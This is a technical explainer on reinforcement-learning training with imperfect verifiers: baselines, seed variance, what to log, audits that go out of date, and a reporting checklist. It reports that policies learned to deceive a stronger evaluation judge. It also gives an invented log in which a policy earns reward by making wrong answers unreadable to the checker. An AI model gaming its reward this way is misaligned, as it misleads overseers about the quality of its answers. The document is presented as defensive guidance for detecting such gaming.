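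A run with a completely random reward is worth adding because some models improve with almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025, and models from other families improved little or got worse. Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided before training to withdraw any result that their random-reward run matched. Training with their own reward reduced how often the model skipped the requested answer format from 24.1% to 2.5%, while the random-reward run ended at 22.1%, so they kept that result.

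Repeated runs matter too. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated a supervised training run three times with different random seeds, the average score varied by 7.7 points. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the 5% significance level, they give the number of runs per setting as roughly

n = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. If σ is 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes six runs of each reward.

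### What to log during training

**Missing verdicts by cause.** The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose training progressed slowly and crashed. The learning algorithm was blamed at first, but an audit found that about 16% of early attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Timeouts invalidated 6–7% of attempts, and a bug in the environment settings corrupted the verdicts on another 6–7% of samples. Fixing these and other faults cut the overall error rate to below 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as common. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have helped.

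Logging missing verdicts would have revealed the timeouts but not the corrupted verdicts, which looked normal. Sending a few known-correct and known-wrong programs through the checker at every step could catch both.

The log should separate causes the policy can influence from those it can't. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, does this by reporting an incomplete software build as a setup failure instead of a zero reward. *Code-A1* (2026) retries an unresponsive sandbox up to five times, then gives the response zero. The paper argues that this produces no update because the whole group gets the same reward, but that is true only if every response in the group gets zero. Otherwise, the sandbox failure counts as a failed response.

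A designer can estimate how much of training the scorer drives alone by counting the groups in which every response gets the same verifier result but the scores still produce an update, then dividing by the number of all groups that produce an update. If 60 out of 100 such updates come from the scores alone, the scorer alone drives about 60% of training. Counting groups works when GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because the squared advantages in any group with unequal rewards then add up to the group size. Without that division, the designer should add up the squared advantages instead. Responses that the verifier didn't check, and whose reward comes only from the scorer, need a separate count.

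**Verifier error rates on current responses.** *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calculated the verifier's error rates at every step from the 256 responses already sampled for training, which was possible because the task had an exact answer. The false positive rate of the verifier that accepted near misses rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Most designers can't check every response, but they can label a sample of recent passes and fails every 50 or 100 steps, weighting the counts as in the initial audit.

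Tracking a trusted evaluation alongside the training reward can show when the two diverge. Huang and colleagues plotted each verifier's reward alongside GPT-4o's judgment of the same training. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that the two curves separated near step 450 when the verifier was Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge. In another study in the survey, policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also deceived the stronger judge used for evaluation, so people should read some of the responses.

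The designer should decide in advance what will stop a run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos chose to stop for a collapse in entropy (the variety of the policy's outputs), responses more than twice their original length, a reward that rose along with formatting failures, or any reward term that reached its maximum early. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign that training is going well. The two positions are compatible, since a collapse can justify stopping even though normal entropy doesn't rule out other problems.

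### Why an audit goes out of date

An audit measures the verifier on one policy's mistakes, but a better policy makes different ones. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions without a reference answer. Its false positive rate was 32% on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions from both models, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

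Weak models tended to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, which left fewer signs of error for the verifier to detect. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

They compared different models, so the result doesn't show how fast errors change while one model trains. Gupta and Joshi cite more direct evidence from one run that treated the policy's most common answer as correct. Over roughly 260 steps, the accuracy of its rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48, even though the training reward went up throughout.

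Some audits stay accurate longer than others. In Zhang's study of leaky unit tests, 16 samples per problem from the untrained model predicted well which problems would produce false positives during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Those errors came from particular problems, whose tests were fixed. A judge's errors depend more on how the policy writes, so a designer should audit a judge more often. The designer should also repeat any audit after changing the checker or the prompts.

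### An invented log

Suppose a designer skips the ordering tests and trains a model on mathematics with 1,000 responses per step. The reward is 0.7 × verdict + 0.3 × score if the check runs, and the score alone if it doesn't.

| Step | Training reward | Pass rate of checked responses | Server faults | Unreadable answers | Trusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 40% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 40% |
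| 100 | 0.49 | 46% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 200 | 0.55 | 50% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 46% |
| 300 | 0.63 | 54% | 1.5% | 22.5% | 42% |

The reward and the pass rate rise throughout training. The pass rate is misleading because more of the policy's wrong answers go unchecked as training continues. By step 300, checked responses average a reward of 0.56 and unchecked ones 0.85. The problem shows up in trusted accuracy only at the end.

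At step 100, the log of missing verdicts by cause shows that answers the verifier can't read have risen from 5 to 15 per 1,000, about 4.5 standard deviations if the responses are independent. The total number of missing verdicts has risen only from 20 to 30, which is easier to dismiss as chance. The designer checks the next few steps, sees the same rate and reads the answers the verifier couldn't. Most are confident, wrong solutions with the final number inside a sentence.

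The designer stops the run and applies the strict cap to unreadable answers, which limits their reward to 0.3 × score. The designer also removes responses affected by server faults from the group before computing the average. Once the four ordering tests pass, the designer restarts training from a checkpoint saved before the rise, because the later policy has already begun to learn the trick. The rows for steps 200 and 300 show what would have happened without the alarm.

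### A reporting checklist

Gupta and Joshi end their October 2026 survey with a protocol for reporting experiments with imperfect verifiers. The protocol mainly covers verifiers, so the right-hand column adds items for a combined reward, some of them from Masud and colleagues.

| Topic | Survey's protocol | Add for a combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, answer-extraction settings and coverage; the grader used for evaluation | The scorer's name and version, the full formula, and any rescaling of scores |
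| Errors | False positive and false negative rates (or J and its uncertainty), measured on the current policy's responses when training begins and again when it finishes; the effects of each error type; attacks on model-based verifiers; rate of invalid responses | The scorer's AUC within prompts; missing verdicts by cause and how the reward treats them |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; best and final checkpoints; variation between seeds | The share of updates driven by the scorer alone |
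| Evaluation | More than one model family; random-reward and format-reward baselines; tests newer than the model | The four baselines above; results at several weights |
| Data | Audited reference answers; released verdicts and code | Released scores and reasons for missing verdicts |

The rate of invalid verifier outputs needs its own entry because it can distort the error rates. Zhou and colleagues counted each invalid output as half a pass. If 20% of outputs are invalid, for correct and wrong responses alike, this scoring lowers J by a fifth even if the verifier is just as accurate on the rest.

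Reporting both the best and the final checkpoint would also show whether a good result came before a collapse. This is unclear for the policy that Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model alone.
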